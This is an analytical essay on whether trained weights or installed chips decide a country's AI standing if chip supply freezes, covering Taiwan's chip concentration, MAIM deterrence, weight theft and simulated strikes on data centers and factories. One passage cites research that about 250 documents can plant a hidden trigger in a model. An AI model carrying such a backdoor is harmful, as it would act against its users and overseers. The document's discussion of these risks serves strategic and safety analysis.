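# Trained weights or installed chips: what decides a country's AI standing if chip supply freezes

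## Weights, chips and algorithms when no new chips arrive

A country's position in artificial intelligence (AI) rests on trained models and on the specialized chips used to train and run them. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, but chips have to be manufactured, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has most of its factories in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced ones. If a war or a blockade stopped deliveries, the chips already installed would be very hard to replace, and a rival might see an advantage in destroying them. Whether such an attack would settle who leads in AI depends on how much a country can still do with its models after losing many of its chips.

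### Models and the chips that run them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers inside that calculation, and they are set by training. During training, a computer runs the network on enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how far each output is from the one the developers wanted, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps until further gains no longer justify the cost. Inference means running the finished model on a user's input, with the weights fixed.

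Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding, on a scale ordinary processors cannot manage in reasonable time. AI chips do many of these operations in parallel, and developers connect them into clusters inside data centers. A project at the frontier, or leading edge of capability, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, launched its H100 in 2022 at $34,000 each.

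A trained model is physically small. Some published models have a trillion weights. Developers now commonly store each weight in 8 bits, or even 4, so a model of that size takes up a terabyte or half of one and fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing compared with training it, and the copy works exactly as well as the original, which the owner still has. Some developers give these files away as "open-weight" models. Domino Theory, in a 2026 analysis of AI and the Taiwan Strait, reports that by September 2025 the Chinese firm Alibaba's Qwen models had become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

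Chips cannot be copied the way weights can. Operators can process many people's requests on one chip at once, but the chip's capacity is fixed, and whatever one owner uses is unavailable to anyone else. The weights are also useless without suitable chips. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so a one-terabyte model needs four of them just to hold it. A handful of such chips is enough to run the model, but serving millions of people takes a great many more.

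### Why supply could freeze

A frozen chip supply is a lasting halt, or near halt, in deliveries of new AI chips, so that owners cannot replace the chips they lose. This has not happened, but it is worth taking seriously because the supply depends on so few firms and places.

An AI chip requires three scarce inputs: logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. TSMC prints the logic, the part that computes, onto silicon wafers. HBM feeds data to the logic at high speed, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. In advanced packaging, TSMC joins the logic and memory on a thin silicon wiring layer. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 the four leading American chip designers were taking 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging and nearly all the world's HBM, but only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers. So in a shortage AI firms can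 outbid phone makers for wafers, but they have very few other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging.

Estimates of the concentration in advanced logic chips are around 90 percent, but some measure TSMC's share and others Taiwan's. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication, and *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts the company's share of the most advanced chips above 90 percent. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips physically come from Taiwan. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC took a smaller share, 72.5 percent, of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure also covers older and simpler chips.

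TSMC's share and Taiwan's share are starting to diverge, because TSMC's plant near Phoenix, Arizona, now makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in volume. The plant's benefit to American supply is limited because all of TSMC's capacity for the packaging that Blackwell needs is in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, TSMC sends everything it makes in Arizona some 7,000 miles there for finishing. No American plant makes or packages HBM either; it comes from South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. New packaging plants in Arizona and Indiana are due to start production in 2028, and the first AI chips to go from wafer to finished part without leaving the United States should appear around 2028 or 2029. Intel offers a partial alternative, since it already does advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico. Google has reportedly booked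 it to package more than 3 million chips in 2028.

The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. TSMC still plans to build mostly in Taiwan, with another 13 advanced fabrication and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to *台积电法说会*, the Chinese financial reporter 张's account of the company's third-quarter 2026 earnings call. The second Arizona plant should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

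A conflict over Taiwan is therefore the most obvious route to a freeze. China claims the island, and its armed forces have held seven major exercises around it since August 2022, by Domino Theory's count, some of them rehearsals of a blockade. Capturing the factories would not keep them running, because production depends on foreign engineers, software updates and steady supplies from Western equipment makers, all of which would be cut off once fighting began. The freeze would be uneven, because the Chinese firm Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain that would keep running. Those chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

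A supply freeze would take a while to reach data centers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If both steps stopped on the same day, chips already packaged could keep arriving for roughly two months.

Other choke points look less likely to stop everything at once. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip. Existing factories would keep the machines they have, so a halt at ASML would probably hit new factories first. Memory supply is tighter, since all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have in effect sold out. Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027, which leaves little spare memory to soften any other shock.

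Supplies of materials can fail too. In 2026, war disrupted the supply of helium, which chipmakers use to draw heat away during manufacturing. Qatar produced about 30 percent of the world's helium, and most of that became unreachable when Iran, at war with Israel and the United States, closed the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, so production could not restart at once even if the strait reopened, according to Axios' April article *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*. Russia restricted its own helium exports that same month, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). Taiwan was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

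The chip factories kept running. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Stored gas, long-term contracts and recycling also gave them more time. A chemist interviewed in November for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no company shutting a plant, even though helium has no affordable substitute (neon might cost 10,000 times as much). TSMC's revenue rose about 16 percent from the second quarter to the third. Revenue is only a rough guide to output, but this looks like a squeeze, far short of a freeze. Buyers could find helium elsewhere, but they could not find a replacement for TSMC's packaging lines.

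### The flow of new chips and the installed stock

Installed compute is the total computing power of the AI chips an actor already has in place. The flow is the computing power added to that stock each quarter. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips worldwide by the end of 2025. American owners hold far more of the resulting computing power than Chinese owners do.

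The computing capacity now being added each year is very large compared with what is already installed. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country whose installed compute grows at that pace starts the year with 100 units and ends it with 250. If it lost half its chips on the first day and supply were frozen, it would stay at 50. If its suppliers instead kept to their schedule, and it had buildings and electricity for the new chips, it would be back at 100 in a little over five months.

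A halt would also prevent any country from overtaking a rival by buying more chips, so countries' shares of the installed chips would shift only through destruction, seizure, smuggling, breakdowns and whatever small production survived. Old chips would stay in frontier work for longer, because there would be no newer chips offering more computing per dollar and per watt to replace them. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model that a developer trained on it.

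When the stock of chips is fixed, any chip an owner uses for inference is unavailable for training or research experiments. New chips normally ease that trade-off. Without them, further gains would have to come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let a developer reach a given capability with less computing. Researchers need some chips to find and test these improvements, but they can use chips that are already installed.

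### Three parts of standing

An actor's standing is its AI position relative to a rival. It has three parts, and an attack on data centers could affect each of them differently. Treating "the lead" in AI as one quantity, as people often do, is too coarse for analyzing a war or a chip shortage.

An actor's **best model**, one part of its AI standing, is the most capable model whose weights it holds and can run. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) judged in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that the models of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were only a few months behind their American competitors, although chip shortages were already slowing China's AI development.

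**Running capacity** is how much work an actor's trained models can do on its chips in a given time. If two countries' best models have identical weights, but one country has 100,000 chips to run its copy on and the other has 10,000 of the same type, the first can answer about ten times as many questions in an hour, or run about ten times as many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at once.

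**Rate of improvement** is how quickly an actor's models get better. It depends on researchers and their ideas, and on chips for experiments and the next training run. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek had to delay a new model because it lacked the computing power. Its existing models worked as well as before.

One view is that if chip supply freezes, a country that loses its clusters loses its AI standing, because it cannot replace the chips and cannot run models without them. A competing view is that standing can outlast the clusters, because trained models survive as copies, spread to other owners and need fewer and fewer chips. Both views could be partly true, since an attack could leave a country with its best model intact but destroy most of its capacity to run models.

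## The arguments for chips and for weights as the deciding asset

The view that a country loses its AI standing when it loses its clusters owes much to a proposal about deterrence. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival might then be able to overpower even nuclear-armed states. Threatened states would sabotage the project first, and the expectation of sabotage would deter each side from attempting it. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured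 destruction.

MAIM can work only if sabotage works, so the case for it depends on reasons to think that AI projects are easy to disable. Those reasons are mostly about hardware.

### Large, exposed and slow to replace

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier development depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The data centers that house it are so big and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, so a rival can find them and hit them with conventional weapons. A powerful state could also block the fragile supply chains for the best chips for months or years. A developer could try to protect itself against these threats, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

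Other analysts agree that data centers are exposed. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, they are expensive to hide and often physically vulnerable; Iranian drones, for example, damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. But if much of either economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, that country's defense planners will also have to consider sabotage and missiles.

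Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider attacks ranging from covert interference with a training run to missile strikes on data centers. A cyberattack that corrupts a training run sets the developer back weeks or months but leaves the chips intact. If a missile destroys a hall of servers, the chips are lost, and the owner can recover that capacity only by buying more.

The paper treats weights mainly as something to keep from terrorists. In a commentary published alongside it, Hendrycks wrote that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would be extremely hard to achieve and was arguably much less crucial. MAIM can therefore work even if the great powers copy each other's models, but it requires that they be able to disable each other's hardware.

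MAIM is also mainly a plan for stopping a model that does not exist yet. Of the three parts of standing, it targets the rate of improvement. Wrecking a cluster halfway through a training run may prevent the next model, but the developer still has any finished models it has stored elsewhere and can run them on whatever chips survive.

### What a freeze adds

MAIM was proposed for a world in which chips keep arriving, where it has an obvious weakness. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a country can rebuild destroyed data centers and move its training runs elsewhere. As long as deliveries continue, it could make up even heavy losses within months.

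A frozen chip supply removes most of the country's ability to recover from a strike. It could build new halls and reconnect the power, but it would have no new chips to put in them. It could move a training run to another site only by taking chips from the work already running there. A strike that would otherwise have delayed the country by some months instead removes part of its installed compute for as long as the freeze lasts.

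This also affects an objection to MAIM from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state that halts its AI development under threat loses essentially as much as one that is attacked, since both lose the program, so it has little reason to give in. In a freeze, the attacked state loses more. A state that halts its next training run keeps its chips and can use them all to run its existing models. A state that refuses and is attacked loses the training run and much of its capacity to run models, and cannot buy either back.

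An attack that does permanent harm also gives the victim more reason to retaliate, so a freeze does not by itself make strikes more likely. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats to attack data centers are credible, because the victim might escalate. They note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect the reaction to a missile strike to be worse.

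A war over Taiwan could cause the freeze and might also lead to strikes on AI infrastructure in the United States. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that such attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting over the island had begun. Because the same war could cause both, the freeze and the strikes are more likely to happen together than their separate odds would suggest.

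A country that took this seriously might spread out and protect its chips in advance. MAIM's supporters mostly advise against that, because they see mutual vulnerability as the source of stability, and a rival could read heavy fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can survive the transition to advanced AI whoever gets there first. A freeze strengthens their case, since a chip that survives an attack is worth much more when its owner cannot replace it.

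### Stolen models and small leads

The main argument for weights is that a rival can steal them. Wildeford and Delaney judge that China could very likely steal an American model today if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own developers fell behind. A thief needs unthrottled access to the files, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and security researchers have studied in detail how hard that access is to get.

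A rival might also hesitate to use a stolen model. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) said China has mixed incentives to steal American AI. Chinese authorities fear what foreign models might contain, and Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model. Even so, Lohn has no doubt that China is actively trying to acquire the technology.

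Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer the point about theft directly. If anything, they concede it, since they describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader does answer it, saying that stealing weights is arguably a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. That is a fair defense of MAIM as a theory of deterrence, but it does little to support the claim that chips decide who leads. If a state can close the gap in best models by copying a file, then weights were at least part of that gap.

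Wildeford and Delaney also doubt MAIM's assumption that the first state to reach ASI would be far ahead of everyone else, because AI progress from 2022 to 2025 was fairly steady and China stayed only about six months behind. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cites a similar, newer estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If leads stay that short, neither country has much to fear from the other's next model, or much reason to bomb the other to stop it.

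Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human involvement. The first country to achieve this could multiply its research effort and leave its rivals far behind, even if it had started only months ahead. They point out that most frontier AI companies are planning for this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined doing ten years of research in one. At that pace, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of progress at today's rate.

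Past gaps cannot settle this, because they come from a period when people still did most of the research. But the best answer to the objection about small leads is also an argument for chips. An automated research program needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. Two countries that began a recursion with identical weights would not improve at the same speed if one had several times the other's installed compute. A rival that stole weights could begin from the same point, but its progress after that would depend heavily on its hardware.

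### Which premises carry the argument

Delaney also broke the MAIM argument into premises and estimated the odds of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. The odds are Delaney's own judgments, and each premise assumes the ones above it are true.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (about 70 percent).
- China will then take sabotage actions that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
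- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25 percent that events will go the way MAIM predicts.

Weight theft would weaken the premise that China will attack more than it would weaken the others. Delaney writes that China might be confident it could follow closely behind, especially if it could keep stealing weights deep into a period of very fast progress. In that case no large gap would open, and China would have nothing to gain from a strike. But Delaney also raises the central difficulty for the weights view, which is that with fewer chips, China might not be competitive even with the same models.

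Whether the United States would back down depends partly on what survived. Delaney considers that it might carry on in hardened underground data centers or through distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model. But computing is now very centralized and relatively easy to destroy, and moving it out of reach would take time, during which China could catch up.

The total is quite sensitive to these judgments. If a war over Taiwan raised the odds of an effective Chinese attack from 60 to 80 percent, the overall figure would rise from 25 to about 34 percent. If easy theft instead lowered the odds to 40 percent, the overall figure would fall to about 17 percent. Both changes to this disputed premise are illustrative and not based on evidence.

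Delaney's 25 percent is also the chance of a delay, not of a change of leader. A six-month delay would use up most of a seven-month American lead in the best models if China's own work continued undisturbed. It would not necessarily affect the American advantage in capacity to run models.

### An illustration: 100 units of chips against 15

The example below calculates how many chips an attacker would have to destroy to overtake its rival in running capacity. The numbers are invented and only show how the quantities are related.

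Side A has 100 units of chips and side B has 15. A also has better models, so that each of its chips does e times as much useful work as one of B's. If an attack destroys a share d of A's chips, A is left with a running capacity of e × 100 × (1 − d), while B still has 15. Writing A and B for the two stocks of chips, B comes out ahead when

d > 1 − B/(eA)

If the models are equally good, e is 1 and B has to destroy more than 85 percent of A's chips. If A's models do three times as much work per chip, the threshold rises to 95 percent. Better models protect A in this case because it can hold its lead with just over 5 surviving units instead of more than 15.

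If B steals A's model, both sides get the same work from each chip, so e falls to about 1 and the threshold drops back to 85 percent. The table shows the case where e starts at 3 and the strike destroys 90 percent of A's chips. Its unit is the work that one of B's chips did with B's original model.

| What B does | A's running capacity | B's running capacity | A's capacity divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
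| Nothing | 300 | 15 | 20 |
| Steals A's model | 300 | 45 | 6.7 |
| Destroys 90 percent of A's chips | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| Does both | 30 | 45 | 0.67 |

Neither the theft nor the strike alone puts B ahead, but the two together do. A country whose weights have already been stolen falls behind after losing fewer chips. Whether a real attack could destroy 85 or 95 percent of a large country's chips depends on how widely they are spread, and analysts have tried to simulate this.

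The example assumes a freeze, and without one the result would not last long. Suppose B does both, but deliveries to both sides continue as planned and each side's stock was due to grow 2.5-fold over the year. A would have more chips than B again in a little over three weeks. That assumes A has somewhere to install them, which is optimistic after losing nine tenths of its capacity, but even a delay several times as long would be short for a war.

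An uneven freeze would help B if B were China, because it could keep adding Huawei's chips while A got none. If B's stock doubled to 30 units, the share of A's chips it would need to eliminate would fall to 70 percent with equal models and to 90 percent with e at 3. A could also attack. If it destroyed half of B's original 15 units, that share would rise to 92.5 percent with equal models and to 97.5 percent with e at 3.

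The weakest part of the example is e, because it treats a better model as a faster version of a worse one. Sometimes that is about right. Suppose B's model solves a certain kind of problem once in ten tries, A's solves it every time, each try costs the same, and a correct answer is easy to recognize. B then needs about ten tries where A needs one, so e is about 10 and the threshold is 98.5 percent. But if B's model can never solve the problem, a thousand copies of it are no better than one. For such tasks e is in effect infinite, and the threshold goes to 100 percent. A stays ahead for as long as it has the handful of chips it takes to load its model. (The ratio can also go the other way: if A's model is very large and does a lot of computing for each answer, e on simple tasks could be below 1.)

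Theft therefore matters most for tasks that only the better model can do. For those tasks, copying the weights lowers the threshold from 100 percent to 85 percent, which no amount of bombing could do. For routine work, where the weaker model is nearly as good, B would gain little from theft and would have to rely on destroying chips.

The formula covers running capacity only, not the best model or the rate of improvement.

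### Stokes on striking or stealing

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) considers both options from the American side. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes takes no position on whether AGI is coming soon, but assumes that it is and asks what the United States and China would do.

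China might reach AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that the trailing state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation. Stokes also notes that conventional munitions can destroy data centers. A strike could come before or after China had AGI, and the US government would need to work out which facilities to hit and with what, while weighing the risk of a general war. Stokes acknowledges that bombing would cross a threshold that the US and China have never crossed.

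The published recommendations are firmer about theft than about the bombing, which drew the headlines. CNAS recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes considers this legally and morally defensible given China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property, but warns that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organized to collect technological secrets.

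Stokes's scenario reverses the earlier example, since the side with the better model now has fewer chips. Suppose China has 15 units of chips and the United States has 100. China would lead in running capacity only if its model did at least 6.7 times as much work per chip. If the United States then stole that model, it would be running the same weights on 6.7 times as many chips. The weights are therefore worth most to the side with the most chips. Stealing them would nearly solve that side's problem, while the side with fewer chips could steal the same weights and still be far behind in running capacity.

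That gives the United States a reason to steal rather than strike, as long as it has more chips than China and can get access to the weights. But the advantage could be temporary. If China's AGI were already speeding up Chinese research, the stolen copy would soon be out of date, and the United States would have to steal again, out-research China with its own copy, or strike China's chips.

The effect of a strike also depends on its timing. CNAS distinguishes the phase in which a state is on the cusp of AGI from the phase in which it already has it, and this distinction matters more for strikes than for theft. Before training is finished, there are no final weights to save, so destroying the cluster could stop the project or at least set it back to its last saved copy. After training, the weights might also be stored elsewhere, in which case the same strike would leave China with its AGI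 but less capacity to run it.

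## Simulations of strikes on data centers and chip factories

Delaney's estimate depended partly on whether China could delay American AI by at least six months. How much China would have to destroy to do that depends on how fast the United States could replace its chips and how much it could do with the chips that survived. In 2026 a researcher whom Delaney had mentored modeled this numerically and found that even extensive attacks on computing would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years but not prevent it.

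That result assumes that some new chips keep arriving, which they would not in a complete freeze. Knowing where the model's delays come from helps show what a freeze would change.

### How the model works

The modeler first sets a target, which is the effective compute a country would need to train a particular kind of AI. Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. If a new method lets a developer match an old model with half the calculations, the developer's effective compute doubles. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same unit, equating an improvement in methods with the extra computing that would have produced the same gain. The targets include a superhuman AI researcher and ASI, and the modeler takes the benchmarks for both from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

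The second step is to forecast each country's chips. The model takes growth in the world total from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and frontier data centers to estimate each country's share and how concentrated its chips are. Because those data contain little about China, the model relies on other estimates, which put China at about 14 percent of world compute. It then lowers China's share to 9 percent by the date of the strike, because it assumes the United States will have closed off some of China's legal imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips.

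Next, the modeler adds software progress, again using the AI Futures Project's work. Developers need chips for experiments, and increasingly for the AI systems that design and run those experiments, so a country that loses chips also discovers better methods more slowly. The modeler assumes that each new method helps equally at every scale, which is a simplification because some methods help more when a developer has more computing power.

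In the last step, the modeler simulates the strike by removing chips on a chosen date and recalculating the country's compute and software progress from then on. The delay is the difference between the original and new dates for reaching the target. For example, a country that reaches the target in July 2031 instead of January 2030 is delayed by 18 months. The modeler varies the share of chips destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the chip supply chain, whether the attacks continue, and whether the defender gives its surviving chips to one project.

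### Data centers, factories or both

The lightest attacks hit only the largest data centers, a few dozen of which could hold most of a country's compute. Simulated attacks that destroyed 50 to 90 percent of present-day compute hardly changed the timeline. Each year adds more compute than the last because factories make more and better chips, so the losses soon become small relative to the new supply.

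Another option is to hit the chip factories instead of the data centers. There are at most ten or so leading-edge factories and advanced packaging plants, and the modeler estimates that losing them would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if ASML and the memory makers survived. An attack limited to TSMC and its Chinese counterpart SMIC would still delay everything else. The longest delay from hitting factories is nearly ten times the longest from hitting data centers.

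The drawback of destroying chip factories is that it works best early. As a country gets closer to superintelligence, it already has most of the chips it needs, so destroying the factories has less effect. An attacker in a hurry would have to go back to bombing data centers.

Striking both data centers and chip factories does not add much to the longest delay, but the attack can come later and still be effective. A defender that has just lost most of its chips depends more on future deliveries, so losing the factories hurts it even when the strike comes late.

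In the heaviest scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the defender's compute, hits the supply chain so that few chips leave the factories, and then keeps destroying 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month. This is much more effective than a single attack, partly because extra chips bring diminishing returns to research. The first losses therefore do relatively little harm, and each further loss does more as the total approaches 100 percent.

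### Replacement with and without new chips

A simple calculation reproduces most of this pattern and also shows what happens in a freeze. Suppose a country has 100 units of chips and its installed compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold rate used earlier. An attack destroys 90 units, and deliveries then continue as planned. After t years, the country has

100 × 2.6^t − 90

units, which is always 90 fewer than planned. It is back at 100 when 2.6^t reaches 1.9, after about eight months. After two years it has 586 units against a planned 676, which puts it about two months behind schedule.

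If no chips arrive, the country stays at 10 units. The freeze alone would have kept it at 100 units instead of the planned 676, and the attack accounts for the further drop from 100 to 10. That tenfold cut would fade within a couple of years with normal deliveries, but it lasts as long as the freeze does.

The same method works for the other attacks. Suppose hitting the factories cuts deliveries by 90 percent and repeated strikes destroy 90 percent of what still arrives, leaving the country with 1 percent of planned deliveries. The table shows how many extra months the country needs to reach the compute it had planned to have three months, one year or two years after the attack.

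| What the attacker destroys | Planned for 3 months later | Planned for 1 year later | Planned for 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% of deliveries | 13 | 24 | 27 |
| Both | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Both, plus 90% of the chips that still arrive | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 90% of installed chips, in a total freeze | never | never | never |

In the factory row of the simulation, losing future deliveries delays the country by little more than a year if it needs only slightly more compute than it already has, and by more than two years if it needs much more. Losing installed chips causes a longer delay when the country needs only slightly more compute than when it needs much more. If an attack causes both losses, the country always has a tenth of the compute it planned, and making up that factor of ten takes 29 months of growth.

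The delays in the table are for hardware only. The simulated delays can be shorter because better methods reduce the amount of hardware a country needs.

Even in the heaviest simulated attack, deliveries fall to 1 percent but still grow 2.6-fold a year, so the country eventually reaches its target. In a complete freeze, it can reach the target only through better methods, which it has to find using a tenth of its chips. A real freeze would probably fall between these two cases. Strikes on factories are the part of the simulated attack that comes closest to causing a freeze, and they cause most of the delay.

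*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, models installed compute as growing whatever a developer does, so a developer that pauses for a year resumes with more chips than it had before. If chip supply froze, it would resume with the same chips, minus any that had broken down.

### Early and late attacks

The modeler's rough estimate is that kinetic attacks delay ASI by one to five years, but no simulated attack in the final year before ASI delayed it by more than three. The two figures are compatible if the longest delays come from earlier attacks, made before most of the chips the defender will need have been built, as the results for factories suggest.

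Attacks on data centers alone would probably cause a delay below the range. If the best attack on factories delays ASI by at most five years, and that is nearly ten times the delay from the best attack on data centers, then the data center attack delays ASI by only about half a year. That would barely meet Delaney's six-month threshold, even if the attack destroyed 90 percent of American chips.

Late attacks also achieve less because there is less work left to slow down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that with ten times the compute, an intelligence explosion (the rapid progress expected once AI does the research) would go about five times as fast. If the same ratio holds in reverse, losing 90 percent of compute would make it five times slower. A developer with one year to go would then need five years, a delay of four years, while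 a developer with three months to go would need fifteen months, a delay of one year.

Four years is longer than the simulated limit of three because the rule assumes the developer has only a tenth of its chips for the whole period, while in the simulation it gets some back. In a total freeze it would get none back, so the three-year limit may be too low for a freeze, though the reversed rule is only a rough guide. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the time from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field at 18 months at full speed. By the same rule, it would take seven and a half years with a tenth of the chips throughout.

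Other rules of thumb give shorter delays. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. That estimate compares the United States and China as they are now, so it may be a poor guide to a period in which AI does most of the research.

Redwood Research's median estimate is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automated a company's research, or about tenfold every two months. Losing 90 percent of its chips would cut the company's effective compute by a factor of ten and also slow its research. Recovering that factor of ten would take about two months at the original pace, but about ten months if research ran at a fifth of the speed.

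An attacker therefore does best by striking early, when it has the least evidence that superintelligence is close. The modeler doubts that any state would start a war over AI on such uncertain grounds. The time available for an early strike may also be shrinking. In 2026 one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers.)

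### Centralization

So far the defender has only waited for new chips. It could also try centralization, which means moving its surviving chips to its leading AI project. In the simulation, the government takes 90 percent of the country's surviving compute, and of any compute added later, and gives it to the leading company. The company uses all of it for research and development: training, experiments and AI research assistants. It stops serving customers, who had used 37 percent of its frontier compute.

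When the defender centralizes its computing in the same month as an attack on both data centers and factories, this nearly cancels the delay. For example, suppose the leading company has 20 of a country's 100 units and uses 37 percent of them to serve customers, which leaves 12.6 for research. An attack destroys 90 percent of the country's chips, including 90 percent of the company's. Without centralization, the company would have 1.26 units for research. With centralization, it gets 9 of the 10 surviving units and uses them all for research, so the country's main research project loses only 29 percent of its computing.

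The 20 percent share is invented, and the result depends on it. A company that started with less than about 14 percent of the country's chips would have more computing power for research after the attack than before, while one that already had most of the chips would gain much less from centralization.

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could backfire for the same reason. It would stop deliveries but leave installed chips intact. If it alarmed the US government into centralizing, the company in the example would go from 12.6 units of research computing to 90. With normal deliveries, the company's computing would grow 2.6-fold a year and take about two years to reach that level. For those two years, the blockade would give the leading American developer more chips than it would otherwise have had. The modeler considers such a miscalculation entirely plausible.

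In a freeze, a country can make this move only once. The company in the bombed country would have 9 units after the attack and still have 9 a year later, when it had planned to have nearly 33. The company in the blockaded country would fall behind its plan after two years. If deliveries resumed, it would also get nine tenths of them, and the advantage would last.

Centralization leaves little capacity for everyone else who uses AI. In the example, the country had 87.4 units for customers, other developers, businesses and the armed forces before the attack, and it has 1 after the attack and centralization. Centralization protects the country's rate of improvement but gives up nearly all its capacity to run AI, which it might badly need in a war. A government could take a smaller share, but then the delay would be longer.

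The modeler thinks governments would very likely centralize after a major attack. Wartime powers would make this easier, although American technology companies have a lot of political influence and some would resist giving up their chips. Chips of different types in dozens of places are also less useful for one large training run than the same number in a single cluster, although they can still run many separate experiments. A 90 percent transfer within the month looks optimistic to me for any real government, so it is best read as an upper limit on what centralization could do.

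The modeler expects the defender to respond to an attack by moving its projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence control and developing AI that could defeat the next one. Both sides would then be less willing to negotiate, and the time the attacker gained would be harder to spend on safety research.

### Delay and relative standing

The simulation measures how long an attack delays one country's future system, but a two-year delay barely changes that country's standing if its rival is delayed just as long. This could easily happen if China attacks. Destroying TSMC's factories would cut off the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers import or smuggle, and an American counterstrike could leave China further behind than before it attacked.

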